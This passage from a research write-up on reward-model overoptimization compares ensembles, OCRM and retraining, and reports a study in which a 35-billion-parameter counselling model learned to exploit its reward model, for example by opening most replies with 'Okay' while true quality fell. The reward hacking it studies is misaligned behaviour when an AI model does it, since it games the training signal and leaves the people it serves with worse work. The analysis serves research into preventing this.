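In best-of-n selection with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and by about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold scale, so they aren't comparable with OCRM's gains. With the noisy labels, mean optimization still led to overoptimization, but the two more cautious methods did not.

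In PPO with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and that penalty noticeably reduced the final gold score. The two cautious methods needed a penalty of only 0.01. Ensembles also still helped with larger proxy reward models and with more training data.

The later experiments by Wolf and colleagues give less support to simple averaging. Their ensembles combined the reward models from successive rounds, each trained on pairs from a different policy. With 70-million-parameter proxies, the average did no better than the newest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging and worst-case optimization both improved substantially and did nearly as well as one reward model trained on all the labels.

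Ackermann and colleagues didn't compare OCRM with an ordinary ensemble of reward models, which would be a useful baseline because successive OCRM rounds resemble training on an average of reward models. By their timings for Pythia 1B, training four extra reward models would take 168 minutes, compared with 104 for OCRM's two corrections. PPO would also have to score every response five times, once with each reward model.

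### Retraining on known exploits

In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tested whether retraining can fix errors that the policy has already found (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*). They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to reply as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. They measured performance with MindEval, a benchmark in which a language model scores mental-health conversations.

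With this reward alone, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the reward-model score kept rising. The policy had picked up patterns that the reward model scored highly, such as beginning replies with "Okay", which grew from almost none to about 60% of replies.

Baldo and colleagues also developed Dynalize, a method in which one language model looks for such habits during training and another checks every response for them. Each habit found lowers the response's reward by 0.5. This kept the final MindEval score at 3.80. Dynalize needs no new human labels, but unlike OCRM or a reference reset, it adds fresh judgements of the policy's current outputs.

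They then used the discovered habits to build about 15,000 new training pairs. The chosen response in each pair showed none of the habits and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. The rejected response to the same prompt showed at least one habit. Adding these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones hardly changed the reward model's test accuracy, which went from 78.48% to 78.61%.

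During training against the new reward model, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. Most of the habits Dynalize found were different from the earlier ones. The retraining may have corrected particular errors in the reward model, but the policy learned to exploit others.

Baldo and colleagues made the new pairs using a rule and the old reward model's scores, with no new human comparisons, so this isn't a direct test of fresh labels or OCRM. Because they selected only high-scoring responses, the pairs largely matched the old reward model's scores, apart from the listed habits. They also retrained the reward model once, whereas Wolf and colleagues saw continued improvement over several rounds of fresh labels.

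Still, the result shows that a reward model can keep its test accuracy and remain easy to exploit. It also raises a problem for methods that add no information about the policy's current outputs. Reweighting can help if the old pairs contain evidence that the reward model has underused, but it can't add evidence that the pairs lack. Ensembles and SignCert-PO, which changes how the policy learns from the scores, are limited to the same evidence.

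The original labels might contain very little evidence about a habit such as beginning responses with "Okay". If the SFT policy began one response in 10,000 that way, about 56 of the 278,496 pairs would compare an "Okay" response with one that began differently. At one in a million, there would probably be one such pair or none. OCRM's main settings could increase the weight of those pairs by only about 0.2%. Once training has raised the share of responses that begin with "Okay" to 60%, 1,000 fresh labels would include about 480 such comparisons.
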